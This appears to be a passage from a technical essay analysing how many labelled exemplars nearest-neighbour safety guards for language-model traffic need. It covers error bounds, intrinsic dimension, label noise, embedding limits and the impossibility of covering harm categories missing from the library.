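If no text at all has η within Δ of ½, the excess error falls exponentially with n. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta bound the chance of disagreeing with the best classifier by 2e^(−cn), but c can be tiny. In terms of distance, their formula becomes

c = Δ^(2+d/α) / (8(2L)^(d/α))

Here L is the smoothness constant in their version of the condition, which uses probability mass instead of distance. Suppose Δ = 0.4, which means at least 90% of annotators would agree on the label of each text. With d = 10 and α = L = 1, c is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the bound stays above 1 until the library has more than 300 million exemplars.

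Yang, Shafaei and Lan (2026), in *Near-Exponential Convergence Rates for kNN Classification based on Boltzmann Margin*, allow some borderline texts, as long as their share falls very fast close to ½:

P(|η(X) − ½| ≤ t) ≤ a·exp(−g·t^(−b))

They take k of order n^((b+2)/(b+2+d/α)) and obtain

error − R* ≤ A·exp(−B·n^(b/(b+2+d/α)))

"Near-exponential" can still be slow. With α = 1, d = 10 and b = 1, the power of n is 1/13. If B = 1, increasing the library from 1,000 to 1,000,000 examples then lowers the bound by a factor of only 3.3. With b = 10, the power is 0.45 and the bound falls much faster. Yang and colleagues tested the theory on one-dimensional synthetic data, and the error curves looked more exponential as b rose. Their tests don't show what b would be for text embeddings.

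They also derive a near-exponential bound for moderate n under the ordinary margin condition. But with the constants in their main theorem, that bound is above 1 for every n it covers, so it provides no guarantee.

### Some problems defeat every learner

A different learning method can't remove the exponential dependence on d for all smooth problems. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that for every learning rule and every c > 1, there is a problem in the d-dimensional unit cube with these properties: η changes by at most c per unit of distance, the Bayes error is 0, and the rule's expected error is still at least ¼ whenever

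n ≤ (c + 1)^d / 2

The proof places the texts on a grid with spacing 1/c, which has (c + 1)^d points. Any assignment of labels to these points is smooth enough, because moving from a safe point to an unsafe neighbor changes η by 1 over a distance of 1/c. A library of the stated size covers at most half of the points, and its labels give no information about the others. Averaged over all possible assignments, any rule is wrong on half of the unseen points, which is at least a quarter of all points. At least one assignment is as bad as this average. With c = 3 and d = 10, 524,288 exemplars are not enough.

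The grid also shows that the earlier bound r/(en) has roughly the right dependence on r. Each grid point can be its own cell, so r = (c + 1)^d. A library of r/2 exemplars can fail badly, while a library of 37r exemplars has an expected error of at most 1%.

The theorem applies equally to trained guards and to a language model that judges retrieved exemplars. However, its proof uses arbitrary labels, whereas real harms follow patterns, and a method does well when its assumptions match those patterns. The kNN rule relies only on nearby texts sharing a label, while a language model has learned much more about which requests are harmful. The lower bound therefore shows that no method works on every smooth problem, but it doesn't show that moderation is one of the hard ones.

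### How well real libraries fit the assumptions

Operators choose what to store, so some libraries look nothing like live traffic. The guard in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) stores only harmful queries, because these form a tight cluster in its feature space while harmless ones vary widely. It compares a query's average distance to its nearest exemplars with a threshold. Every exemplar has the same label, which makes a vote pointless, so the theorems above don't cover this guard.

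Careful selection can do better than random sampling. An operator who knew all the cells could store one exemplar in each and leave no missing mass, using r exemplars instead of 37r. But the r/(en) bound assumes random draws, so it gives no limit on how much a curator has overlooked.

A balanced library also changes the classifier that the guard approaches as the library grows. Suppose half of the exemplars are unsafe but only 2.7% of the traffic is, and that the exemplars with each label resemble live texts with the same label. Where the nearby exemplars are evenly split, only 2.7% of live queries are unsafe. With enough exemplars, a majority vote will therefore flag any text with more than a 2.7% chance of being unsafe. That is the best rule if a miss is 36 times as bad as a false alarm, which may suit a cautious operator, but it doesn't minimize the error rate.

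Even when the library matches the traffic well, 100 exemplars may be too few. The hidden-state vote reached an AUROC of only 0.742 on short harmful-content prompts, even though Ronchetti took the library and the test prompts from the same benchmark. Removing test prompts that nearly duplicated an exemplar may have made the test harder than live traffic, however. The much higher score on short hallucination prompts probably comes from a broad separation between the two labels. Close matches can't explain it, because the average neighbor distance there was 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees.

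Labels are also often wrong. *Protect* (2025) relabeled existing safety data with the help of a teacher model, and about a fifth of the labels changed. Suppose a fifth of a library's labels are flipped at random, and the correct label for each of a query's neighbors is the same as the query's. A single neighbor then gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time, but a majority vote among 13 neighbors is wrong only 0.7% of the time. With 30% of the labels flipped, the majority is wrong 6% of the time.

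A trained guard can tolerate random flips too. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), a classifier with 395 million parameters lost only about 0.8 points of F1 for every 10% of training labels flipped. Real labeling mistakes are less random. According to *Protect*, many of the original labels came from keyword tagging, which can mislabel a whole group of similar texts in the same way. Voting can't correct those mistakes because the neighbors all have the same wrong label.

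Operators also can't easily check whether the conditions hold. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, note that smoothness and closeness to the boundary are hard to estimate from real data. They prefer guarantees based on clusters, which people can find and interpret, but a library's clusters can't reveal kinds of text the library lacks. A more direct check is to label a random sample of live traffic and test the guard on it. When harm is rare, a precise estimate requires labeling many posts. If a guard caught 26 of the 27 harmful posts in a sample of 1,000, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate would still run from 81% to 99.9%.

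Such a test also goes out of date, because traffic changes while the theorems assume a fixed distribution. There is little evidence on how fast this happens to guards in use. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), for example, simulates change by adding held-out categories of harm to recorded traffic on a fixed schedule, but does not test naturally occurring change.

The embeddings can also change when the operator updates the embedding model. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) simulated such updates by shifting the embeddings given to a fixed, trained safety classifier. Shifts below a magnitude of 0.01 had little effect on its performance, but shifts above 0.02 made it close to random. A nearest-neighbor guard would also fail if it compared new embeddings with old ones. Its operator can avoid this by keeping the original texts and re-embedding the whole library after each update.

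## How many exemplars does an embedding space need?

To turn the bound r/(en) into a library size, we need r, the number of cells that cover the region where texts fall. Each cell must be narrower than γ, the smallest distance between a safe text and an unsafe one. Suppose the region is a d-dimensional ball four times as wide as γ. No cell can have more volume than a ball of width γ, which has 1/4^d of the region's volume, so covering the region takes at least 4^d cells. With r = 4^d, keeping the expected missing mass at 5% takes n = r/(0.05e) exemplars, or about 7.4 per cell.

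| Dimension d | Cells (4^d) | Exemplars, worst case | Exemplars, evenly spread traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,024 | 7,500 | 3,100 |
| 10 | 1.0 million | 7.7 million | 3.1 million |
| 15 | 1.1 billion | 7.9 billion | 3.2 billion |
| 20 | 1.1 trillion | 8.1 trillion | 3.3 trillion |

In the worst case, one cell receives about 86% of the queries, and the rest are spread so thinly that each remaining cell receives only one exemplar on average. The 7,050 exemplars in Class-RAG's main library would then be enough only if d were at most just under 5, and kNNGuard's 100 only if d were below 2.

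The width of the region matters as much as d. If the region were twice as wide as γ instead of four times as wide, r would be about 2^d, and 7,500 exemplars would be enough for d = 10. An embedding model that moves safe and unsafe texts farther apart can therefore reduce the number of exemplars needed by far more than an operator could collect.

### Clustered traffic needs far fewer

The table assumes that texts fill the whole ball, but people write constantly about some subjects and never write about most others. If all traffic fell into 500 clusters, each narrower than γ, r would be 500 in any dimension, and about 3,700 exemplars would be enough.

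The clusters don't have to contain everything. For any choice of s cells,

expected missing mass ≤ s/(en) + share of traffic outside those s cells

If 300 tight clusters receive 97% of the traffic, 5,500 random exemplars bring the first term down to 2%. The total is then 5%, even if the other 3% of texts are scattered over trillions of cells. But the scattered texts may include the harmful ones, which made up only 2.7% of the random Bluesky posts. A library could therefore meet the 5% target without covering any harmful texts.

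Chen and Shah describe guarantees of this kind for time-series forecasting, product recommendation and medical imaging. The amount of data needed depends on the number of clusters and the noise. The clusters must also be far enough apart that noise rarely makes a point look like it belongs to the wrong one. The office library's requests B and C, about real and fake emails from IT, would be hard to separate this way.

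### Why d is not the length of the vector

With d = 384, the length of a small embedding, the formula behind the table gives a number with more than 230 digits. The relevant d is much smaller. *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Kpotufe, 2011) defines the local dimension near a query as d if multiplying the radius of a ball around the query by a factor ε < 1 leaves at least ε^d/C of its probability, for some constant C. If the texts lie on a flat sheet, halving the radius leaves about a quarter of the ball's texts inside, whether the sheet is in a space of 3 coordinates or 384.

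The earlier estimate of the distance to the k-th neighbor, (k/n)^(1/d), therefore holds with this local d. Kpotufe proves that the squared error in estimating η, the chance that a text is unsafe, can fall at a rate close to n^(−2/(2+d)), and that no method can beat this rate on all such problems. Because d is local, the same number of exemplars can cover one topic well and another poorly. Kpotufe also gives a way to choose k for each query without knowing d. The method raises k while the squared distance to the k-th neighbor stays below a constant divided by k, so fewer neighbors vote when they are far from the query.

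Reeve and Brown (2018) prove the corresponding result for classification in *Minimax rates for cost-sensitive learning on manifolds with approximate nearest neighbours*. If the texts lie on a smooth curved surface, the earlier rate under the smoothness and margin conditions still holds, with d as the surface's dimension. The result also covers errors that are weighted unequally, for example when a missed harm counts more than a false alarm.

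Vector length can still affect how large a library must be before a theorem applies. A theorem in *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression* (2017) requires

k ≥ 256 · D · ln²(4/δ) · ln n

where D is the vector length and δ the allowed chance of an unlucky library. For D = 384 and δ = 5%, the smallest permitted k is larger than the whole library until n passes about 30 million. The theorem describes how error falls in enormous libraries and guarantees nothing for one of 7,050.

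### Estimates of d for text

Researchers usually estimate d from the distances between neighbors. In d dimensions, the number of texts within distance t of a point grows like t^d, so the second neighbor is typically 2^(1/d) times as far away as the first. That makes it 41% farther when d is 2, 7% when d is 10 and 3.5% when d is 20. An estimator called TwoNN works back from these ratios to d. The maximum-likelihood estimator uses k neighbors:

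d̂(x) = [ (1/(k−1)) Σᵢ ln(T_k/Tᵢ) ]⁻¹

Here Tᵢ is the distance from x to its i-th neighbor, and i runs from 1 to k − 1.

Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, applied TwoNN to 10,000 Wikipedia texts and several embedding models. The estimates of d ranged from about 11 to 81, for vectors of up to 4,096 numbers. Some of these models take an instruction describing the task, and d can depend heavily on that instruction. For one model, d was about 16 with clustering instructions, 37 with classification instructions and 81 with instructions for search queries. An operator might therefore reduce the library a guard needs by changing only the instruction.

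For hidden states like those in kNNGuard, the closest measurements come from *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025), which estimated the intrinsic dimension of last-token states from 28 models answering multiple-choice questions. The estimates ranged from about 5 to 37, while the states had 768 to 4,096 coordinates. The estimates often peaked in the middle layers and fell toward the end, so kNNGuard's nine layers may need different numbers of exemplars.

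The number of exemplars one harm needs depends on the dimension of its rewordings. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) estimates the dimension of language models' variations on a single medical text. The estimates were 10 to 21 for one model and 4 to 32 for another, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed. So even the rewordings of one request can vary in too many directions for a small library to cover closely.

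The table's formula gives about 130 trillion exemplars at d = 22, the low end for classification instructions. Guards with 100 exemplars do better than chance, so real texts must be far more clustered, or their labels far more regular, than in the worst case.

The estimates of d are unreliable. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) show in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that common estimators fall well short of the true value when d is high. They also prove that the layers of a typical network can't increase the true dimension, although the estimates rise in early layers. The estimates rise because the distances to near and far neighbors grow by similar amounts there, which brings their ratios closer to 1. Strictly, a language model's hidden states have dimension zero, because there are only finitely many texts of a given length. The estimates are better read as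 a rough description of how neighbors are spaced at the distances researchers sampled.

An operator can measure that spacing directly by computing the average distance from live queries to their nearest exemplar, first with a random half of the library and then with all of it. Doubling the library should shorten the distance by about 13% if d is 5, but by only 3.4% if d is 20.

Separating harmful from harmless texts may take far fewer dimensions than representing the texts. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) describes linear classifiers trained on a language model's hidden states to detect different kinds of harm. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the classifiers' combined squared weights. A distance that emphasized this direction could lower the effective d, but learning that distance would require labeled harms, and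 a new kind of harm might not lie along the same direction.

### Errors that no library can remove

kNNGuard's sentence-embedding model cuts texts off after 256 tokens, so two contracts that differ only on the ninth page get the same vector. If only one is harmful, the guard can't tell them apart, whatever exemplars its library contains. Such shared vectors raise the Bayes error R*, the lowest error rate the guard can achieve.

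If 2% of traffic falls on vectors shared by safe and unsafe texts, and a quarter of the texts at each of these vectors are unsafe, any guard will misclassify at least 0.5% of all traffic. The guard with the fewest errors passes every text at these vectors, including the unsafe ones.

Texts with nearly the same vector make γ smaller without raising the floor. Halving γ multiplies the number of cells by 2^d, which is about 1,000 when d is 10. In practice, a guard can seem to have reached its floor when it could still improve, but only with a library too large to build.

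Cover and Hart's limit gives a way to estimate the floor. Solving R₁ ≤ 2R*(1 − R*) for R*, where R₁ is the 1-nearest-neighbor error in an unlimited library, gives

R* ≥ (1 − √(1 − 2R₁)) / 2

R* also can't exceed R₁. To estimate R₁, the operator finds each exemplar's nearest other exemplar and counts how often the two labels differ. If they differ 10% of the time, R* is between about 5.3% and 10%.

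The calculation is an estimate, since R₁ is the error with an unlimited library. In a small library, some neighbors are too far away to be informative, which raises the measured error and can push the estimated floor above the true one. The operator can check for this by measuring the error with a quarter, half and all of the library. If the error is still falling as the library grows, more exemplars should help.

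Wrong labels also inflate the estimate. If a fifth of the labels are flipped at random, nearest neighbors have different labels 32% of the time even with a perfect embedding, and the formula returns a lower bound of 20%. Comparing two embedding models on the same labeled texts reduces this problem, because the labeling mistakes are the same for both.

### What a single vector can represent

A guard can also fail because the embedding ranks the wrong exemplars first. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, ask how long vectors must be for every set of k stored texts to be the top result for some query. They require each text in the set to have a cosine similarity at least 2m above that of every other text, and prove that

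C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/m)^D

where C(n, k) is the number of sets of size k. The proof counts volumes. Queries for two different sets must be at least 2m apart, so balls of radius m around the queries don't overlap. All of these balls fit inside one of radius 1 + m, which limits how many there can be.

This limit is not a problem for existing guards. With m = 0.1 and k = 13, vectors need at least 16 numbers for a library of 100 exemplars and at least 39 for one of 7,050. The small model in kNNGuard produces vectors of 384 numbers. A guard also doesn't need to retrieve every possible set of exemplars, since any neighbors with the right label work.

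Real embedding models perform far worse than the geometry allows. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short descriptions of what people like, with queries such as "who likes apples?" Each query had two correct descriptions, and state-of-the-art single-vector models struggled to place even 20% of the correct descriptions in their top 100 results. In a version with only 46 descriptions, the best embedding model's top two results included fewer than 60% of the correct ones, although vectors of just 12 numbers can solve this version perfectly if they are chosen freely instead of produced by a model from text. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model given all 46 descriptions and the queries together, answered every query correctly.

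LIMIT resembles a guard's task when a query contains one harmful detail among many harmless ones. A single vector has to summarize all of them, so the harmful detail may have little effect on which exemplars are nearest. In a retrieve-then-judge guard, the judge can still detect that detail, but perhaps without a relevant exemplar to help.

Longer vectors are probably not the solution. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that vectors can reach nearly the best possible margin m* with a length proportional to (1/m*)² · log n. When each query has at most k relevant texts, a length of order k log n is enough. They also found that a sigmoid loss succeeded with much shorter vectors than InfoNCE, the loss Weller and colleagues used to optimize vectors directly.

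However, some patterns of relevance allow only a tiny margin. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) constructs cases where a single vector per text must be exponentially long, while a moderate number of vectors per text is enough. On the paper's benchmark of such cases, fine-tuning barely helped single-vector models but substantially improved models that store several vectors per text. A nearest-neighbor guard could use such a model too, but it would need more storage and its comparisons would be slower.

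### Faster search and smaller libraries

Exact search requires a lot of computation with the millions of exemplars in the table. Reeve and Brown analyze approximate search in which the farthest neighbor returned is at most θ times as far away as the true k-th neighbor. Their error bound has the same power of n as the bound for exact search but is larger by a factor of θ^(α(1+β)).

A constant factor can still matter when error falls slowly with n. With α = 1, the larger bound equals the bound for an exact search of a library θ^(2+d) times smaller. At d = 10, the library would be about 3 times smaller for θ = 1.1 and 130 times smaller for θ = 1.5. These are worst-case losses, and they apply only to search methods that keep within θ. Locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to put similar vectors in the same bucket, has a theoretical accuracy guarantee, according to Chen and Shah.

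Shorter vectors also speed up the search. Reeve and Brown show that shortening every vector by multiplying it by a suitable random matrix preserves the rate. The required length depends on d and on how sharply the surface of texts bends, but not on the original length or the library's size. Reducing θ from 1.5 to 1.1 makes the required length about 16 times greater.

Cutting vectors short can also work. Tsukagoshi and Sasano kept the first 8 of several thousand coordinates in two models and lost little accuracy in classification. But they used logistic regression, which learns which coordinates matter. Their retrieval tests are closer to a kNN guard because they rank texts by cosine similarity. In those tests, cutting one model's vectors from 3,584 coordinates to 512 lowered the score by about 1.5 points.

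If safe and unsafe texts are at least γ apart, the operator can also keep one exemplar in each occupied cell and discard the rest. This preserves the r/(en) guarantee because no occupied cell becomes empty. At d = 5, it reduces the 7,500 exemplars in the table to at most 1,024. The guard should then use k = 1, since with k = 13 most of the votes would come from other cells. If labels are noisy, the operator can take a majority vote within each cell before discarding exemplars.

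Clustering by frequency has no such guarantee and tends to lose rare cases. The usual method, k-means, places a fixed number of centers to minimize the total squared distance from texts to their nearest center. Suppose ten gambling requests are each at squared distance 0.5 from the nearest center. Giving them their own center would reduce the total by at most 5. Splitting a cluster of 1,000 password requests reduces it by 10 if the split lowers their average squared distance by just 0.01, so minimizing the total favors splitting the password cluster. The gambling requests then stay in a cluster about something else, and a library that keeps only each cluster's central text omits them.

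A better rule for rare cases is to keep adding the text farthest from everything already in the library. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta mention this rule as a way to choose texts for labeling. If the operator continues until every collected text is within γ of an exemplar, the ten gambling requests will have at least one exemplar nearby. The rule also picks garbled and irrelevant texts, so moderators would spend part of their time labeling those.

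## What can be guaranteed for a category the library lacks?

All of these rules select from texts the operator has already collected, so none of them can add a gambling request to the library if nobody has collected one.

The effect on recall shows how much this matters. If a share a of the harmful queries belongs to absent categories, then

recall = (1 − a) × recall on covered harms + a × recall on absent harms

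Suppose the absent category makes up a = 4% of harmful queries, and the guard catches 95% of the covered harms but only 20% of the absent ones. Its total recall is 0.96 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.20 = 92.0%, and the absent category accounts for 40% of the misses. Perfect recall on the covered harms would raise the total only to 96.8%.

The 20% is only an illustration, and experiments that hold out whole categories give real figures. The operator can't control a. If users notice that gambling requests get through and send more of them, until they make up 20% of harmful queries, total recall falls to 80% even though the guard hasn't changed.

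### When more exemplars help

The earlier bound on the missing mass assumed that exemplars and queries come from the same distribution. Without that assumption, let pᵢ be the probability that an exemplar falls in cell i, and qᵢ the probability that a query does. Then

expected missing mass = Σ qᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

Suppose the library distribution P undersamples each cell by at most a factor of w, so that pᵢ ≥ qᵢ/w. The same steps then give a bound of w·r/(en), where r is the number of cells. The operator needs w times as many exemplars to reach the same bound as with a library that mirrors traffic, but the bound still goes to zero as the library grows.

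The 2012 paper *Domain adaptation* studies the general question of whether a larger sample from the wrong distribution can replace a sample from the right one. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), the 2012 paper's theorem on the nearest-neighbor rule led to the first positive result on how many examples are enough when the learner has no data from the distribution it will face.

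For an absent category, w may be very large or infinite. If gambling requests make up one in 100,000 texts under P, a library of 7,050 random exemplars has a 93% chance of containing none. If P gives them probability zero, for instance because all the exemplars come from a dataset that leaves out gambling, the term for that cell is qᵢ for every n, so adding more exemplars from the same dataset would not reduce it.

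### Two worlds with the same library

A guard might guess correctly on queries that fall in an empty cell, but a short argument shows that no guard can guarantee this from its library alone.

Suppose a bank and a casino have identical libraries with no text about gambling, and their users send the same queries. The bank forbids help with gambling and the casino allows it, but their policies otherwise agree. Let U be the region of the embedding space where the gambling requests fall, and let u be its share of the traffic.

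1. P gives U probability zero, so every possible library is equally likely at the bank and at the casino.
2. The guard computes its verdict from the query and the library. It therefore flags any given text in U with the same probability f in both places.
3. At the bank, the guard is wrong about this text with probability 1 − f. At the casino, it is wrong with probability f. The two probabilities add up to 1.
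4. Averaging over U, the guard's error rates on U at the bank and at the casino also add up to 1. At least one of them is 50% or more, so in at least one of the two places the guard errs on at least u/2 of all traffic.

The proof applies to any guard that has to answer, including one that guesses at random. A guard that is allowed to abstain can avoid the error if it can recognize that a query is in U.

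Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, use the same argument against a stronger learner, which also sees any number of unlabeled texts from the live traffic. These texts don't help, because the bank and the casino receive the same ones. In both worlds, each text has the same correct label in the library as in the traffic, so the covariate-shift assumption holds. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that this popular assumption guarantees nothing by itself.

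The proof also shows that catching more absent harms means more false alarms where the same requests are allowed. The average of f over U is both the guard's recall on gambling requests at the bank and its false-alarm rate on the same requests at the casino. A guard that catches 95% of them at the bank would therefore block 95% of them at the casino. AISIX can block everything that doesn't resemble an entry on its allow list, which catches absent harms but also produces these false alarms. A kNN guard whose nearest exemplars are all safe does the opposite and passes nearly everything in U.

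However, the proof assumes that the guard has the same information in both worlds. The judge in a retrieve-then-judge guard such as Class-RAG has learned about harm from far more text than its library contains. If the absent category is poison recipes, that text probably shows that people treat them as harmful, so a world in which they are harmless isn't a serious possibility. If the category is gambling, the text may show that many companies forbid it, but it can't establish whether this bank does. The impossibility is therefore most relevant to guards that rely only on their exemplars, and to harms that depend on the operator's own policy.

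### How far a label reaches

The guard could do better if texts near an exemplar usually shared its label. Another construction by Ben-David and colleagues shows that closeness alone doesn't ensure this. Points lie along a line at intervals of ξ. The odd-numbered points are safe exemplars, and the even-numbered points are unsafe queries. Every query is only ξ from an exemplar, but a guard that copies the nearest exemplar's label misses every unsafe query. Moving the points closer together doesn't help, because the labels still alternate.

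The smoothness condition rules this out. With α = 1, the chance of harm η changes by at most L per unit of distance. If an exemplar is certainly safe, so that η = 0 there, a query at distance r satisfies

η(query) ≤ L·r

If r is below 1/(2L), η is below ½ and "safe" is the right verdict. Between 1/(2L) and 1/L, the query could have either label, although the exemplar still guarantees that η is below 1. Beyond 1/L, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer constrains η.

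This reach can be short, as in the office library, where the unsafe password request is only 0.28 from the safe exemplar B in straight-line distance. If both labels are certain, η rises from 0 to 1 over that distance, so L is at least 3.5. An exemplar's label is then guaranteed only for requests within 0.14 of it, and the exemplar gives no information about requests more than 0.28 away. The gambling request is 0.63 from its nearest exemplar, D, so the library doesn't limit what its correct label could be.

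A better embedding model would have a smaller L, but L has a lower limit. Vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so if the space contains one certainly safe text and one certainly unsafe text, L is at least ½. No label is then guaranteed to hold beyond a distance of 1, which is a cosine distance of 0.5. In Ronchetti's hallucination test of kNNGuard, the average neighbor was farther away than that, yet the hidden-state vote was almost perfect on short texts. So a guard can work well where the smoothness bound guarantees nothing, but the operator then has to rely on tests, which can't cover a category nobody has thought of yet.

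The operator also has to know L where there are no exemplars. Data don't determine a function outside the region they come from, so *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) explicitly assumes that the function behaves no more extremely outside that region than inside it. From this assumption, it derives upper and lower bounds on the function, which coincide where there are data and can differ elsewhere. A guard could use such bounds to give a verdict only when both are on the same side of ½. But the assumption is about the region without data, so the operator can't use the library to confirm it.

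### Harms just outside the library

Smoothness helps when the missing texts are more extreme versions of covered ones. *Harnessing the Power of Vicinity-Informed Analysis for Classification under Covariate Shift* (Fujikawa, Akimoto and colleagues, 2024) gives an example on a line from −1 to 1, which we can read as a scale from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. The chance that a text at x is harmful is η(x) = (1 + x)/2. Queries are spread evenly over the whole line, but exemplars only over the part from −7/8 to 7/8, so one query in eight falls outside the library's range.

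A query at x = 1 has no exemplar within 1/8, however large the library gets. But it is certainly harmful, and η falls by only ½ per unit of distance, so every text within ½ of it is more likely harmful than not. Exemplars between ½ and 7/8 can therefore vote on it correctly. Fujikawa and colleagues call these surrounding points the query's vicinity:

vicinity of x = all x′ with 2L‖x − x′‖^α < |η(x) − ½|, together with x itself

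They prove that a kNN rule's excess error in this example shrinks roughly like ln(n)/√n, even though the library never covers the ends of the line.

The choice of k matters here. Fujikawa and colleagues simulated similar problems with 256 to 262,144 exemplars from the narrower range and 10 from the full range. As the number from the narrower range grew, the error kept falling when k was chosen by their theory, but not when it was chosen by an older one. Under the older theory, exemplars from the narrower range are useless because they don't cover every query, so k stays the same however many of them there are, and the noise in the vote never averages out.

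A library of moderately explicit threats might cover very explicit ones in this way. The gambling request is different because its nearest exemplars have the wrong label, so no nearby exemplar can correct them. Fujikawa and colleagues warn that their guarantee may fail when the two regions are far apart.

### The transfer exponent

A library can cover some topics thinly, to varying degrees, without missing a whole category. It might have many texts about office finances, a few about office bets and almost none about running a card game. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, measure this thinning with a number called the transfer exponent. They write it as γ, but we use τ because γ already stands for the gap between safe and unsafe texts.

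Take a ball of radius r around a typical query, and let Δ be the width of the whole space. P and Q have transfer exponent τ if, for some constant c > 0 and every radius up to Δ,

P(ball) ≥ c · Q(ball) · (r/Δ)^τ

When the radius halves, the library's share of the ball can drop by an extra factor of 2^τ compared with the traffic's share. The smallest τ that satisfies the condition describes the pair. This exponent has three main cases.

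**Full overlap, τ = 0.** The library undersamples every region by at most a constant factor, as with w above.

**Under partial overlap, τ is between 0 and infinity.** This can occur when the density of exemplars falls to zero at a point where queries still occur. If the density falls like |x|^τ near that point, where x is the displacement from it, and queries are spread evenly, the exponent is τ. Partial overlap also occurs when the traffic has fewer dimensions than the library. If the library's texts vary in 15 directions and a specialized assistant's traffic varies in only 10 of them, τ is 5.

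**The no-overlap case (τ = ∞)** applies whenever some region receives queries but no exemplars, even if the rest of the space is well covered. It also applies when the traffic varies in more directions than the library. A library built from general traffic may therefore work for a specialized assistant, but the reverse may fail.

Suppose the guard has n_P exemplars from the library distribution and n_Q labeled texts from live traffic. Under the earlier smoothness and margin conditions, and if no part of the traffic is too sparse, Kpotufe and Martinet prove that a kNN rule with a suitable k achieves

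excess error ≤ constant × (n_P^(d₀/(d₀ + τ/α)) + n_Q)^(−(1+β)/d₀), with d₀ = 2 + d/α

Here d is the dimension of the traffic, α describes the smoothness and β describes how rare borderline texts are. With τ = 0 and n_Q = 0, this is the rate for a library that matches its traffic. If the traffic has sparse regions, d₀ becomes 2 + β + d/α.

The expression in parentheses converts library exemplars into an equivalent number of labeled live texts. The table gives this number for the 7,050 exemplars in Class-RAG's main library, with α = 1 and d = 10, ignoring constant factors.

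| Overlap | τ | Equivalent number of labeled live texts |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 7,050 |
| Partial | 5 | 520 |
| Partial | 12 | 84 |
| None | ∞ | 1 |

At τ = 5, labeling 1,000 live texts, as Majumdar's team did with the Bluesky posts, would contribute more than the whole library does. Kpotufe and Martinet also show that no other method can improve on this rate for all problems of this kind, even with exact information about which texts occur in the library and in the traffic. So, as in the two-world argument, unlabeled traffic can't replace labels.

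### When only a small share is missing

Taken literally, τ = ∞ would write off a library because of a single absent category. Kpotufe and Martinet therefore extend the result to a library that covers all but a share ε of the traffic. The rate above still applies to the covered part, with its own finite τ. The missing part adds at most

min(ε, constant × (1 + n_Q)^(−(1+β)/d₀))

Without labeled traffic, the extra error is at most about ε, and it stays there no matter how many exemplars the operator adds to the library. The error eventually shrinks if the operator has labeled traffic.

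Like the earlier guarantees, this one limits only the average error. If 2.7% of traffic is harmful, as in the Bluesky sample, and 4% of that harmful traffic belongs to a category the library lacks, a guard could miss all of it and its overall error would rise by only 0.11 percentage points.

Kpotufe and Martinet also describe how to choose which live texts to label when τ is unknown, building on a method by Christopher Berlind and Ruth Urner. The operator pools the library with a batch of unlabeled traffic and finds each live text's 2k nearest points in the pool. The operator labels the text only if fewer than k of those points already have labels. The full procedure repeats this check for a range of values of k, and its error comes within logarithmic factors of the best possible rate.

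Suppose k = 13 and the batch contains 50 gambling requests in a tight cluster. The 26 points nearest to the first request are all unlabeled gambling requests, so the operator has to label it and keep labeling others in the cluster until the rest have enough labeled neighbors. But if the batch contains only three gambling requests, most of the 26 nearest points may be labeled exemplars about other subjects. In that case, the procedure would require no labels, and the gambling requests would remain uncovered.

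### Averaging over thin coverage

The transfer exponent describes the worst place in the traffic. Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, instead averages over all of it, using a quantity called the transfer function:

T(s) = average of p(X)^(−s) over queries X

where p is the density of exemplars at the query. Queries in thinly covered places have a small p and contribute large values. The largest s for which the average stays finite, written s* here, determines how fast the library helps. For a library with no labeled traffic, and apart from logarithmic factors, the squared error in estimating η falls like

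n^(−min(s*, 2α/(2α + d)))

With α = 1 and d = 10, the best possible exponent is 1/6, so halving the error takes 64 times as many exemplars. If s* is only 0.1, halving the error takes 1,024 times as many.

This theory requires the exemplars and queries to be spread fairly regularly at small scales, but it also covers unbounded spaces, where the transfer exponent is infinite. Under some conditions, it shows that combining library exemplars with labeled traffic gives a faster rate than either alone. However, it doesn't give a useful guarantee for an absent category either. Where p is zero, p^(−s) is infinite for every positive s, so s* is 0 and the bound never falls.

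### Theories of retrieval assume that there is something to retrieve

The results so far concern guards that vote. For guards that pass the retrieved exemplars to another model, Basu, Rawat and Zaheer (2022) provide the closest theory in *Generalization Properties of Retrieval-based Models*. They mainly study a method that collects every stored example within a radius r of the query, fits a small model to just those examples, and uses it to classify the query.

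Choosing the radius r involves the same trade-off as choosing k for a vote. A larger radius includes examples less like the query, and a smaller one leaves fewer examples to fit.

Basu and colleagues' bound assumes that queries come from the same distribution as the stored examples and that the probability of retrieving nothing is exactly zero. An absent category breaks both assumptions. In the office library, a radius of 0.5 finds exemplars B and C for the password request but nothing for the gambling request. Enlarging the radius to 0.9 would satisfy the second assumption for the gambling request, but only by retrieving D and E, two safe texts about passwords.

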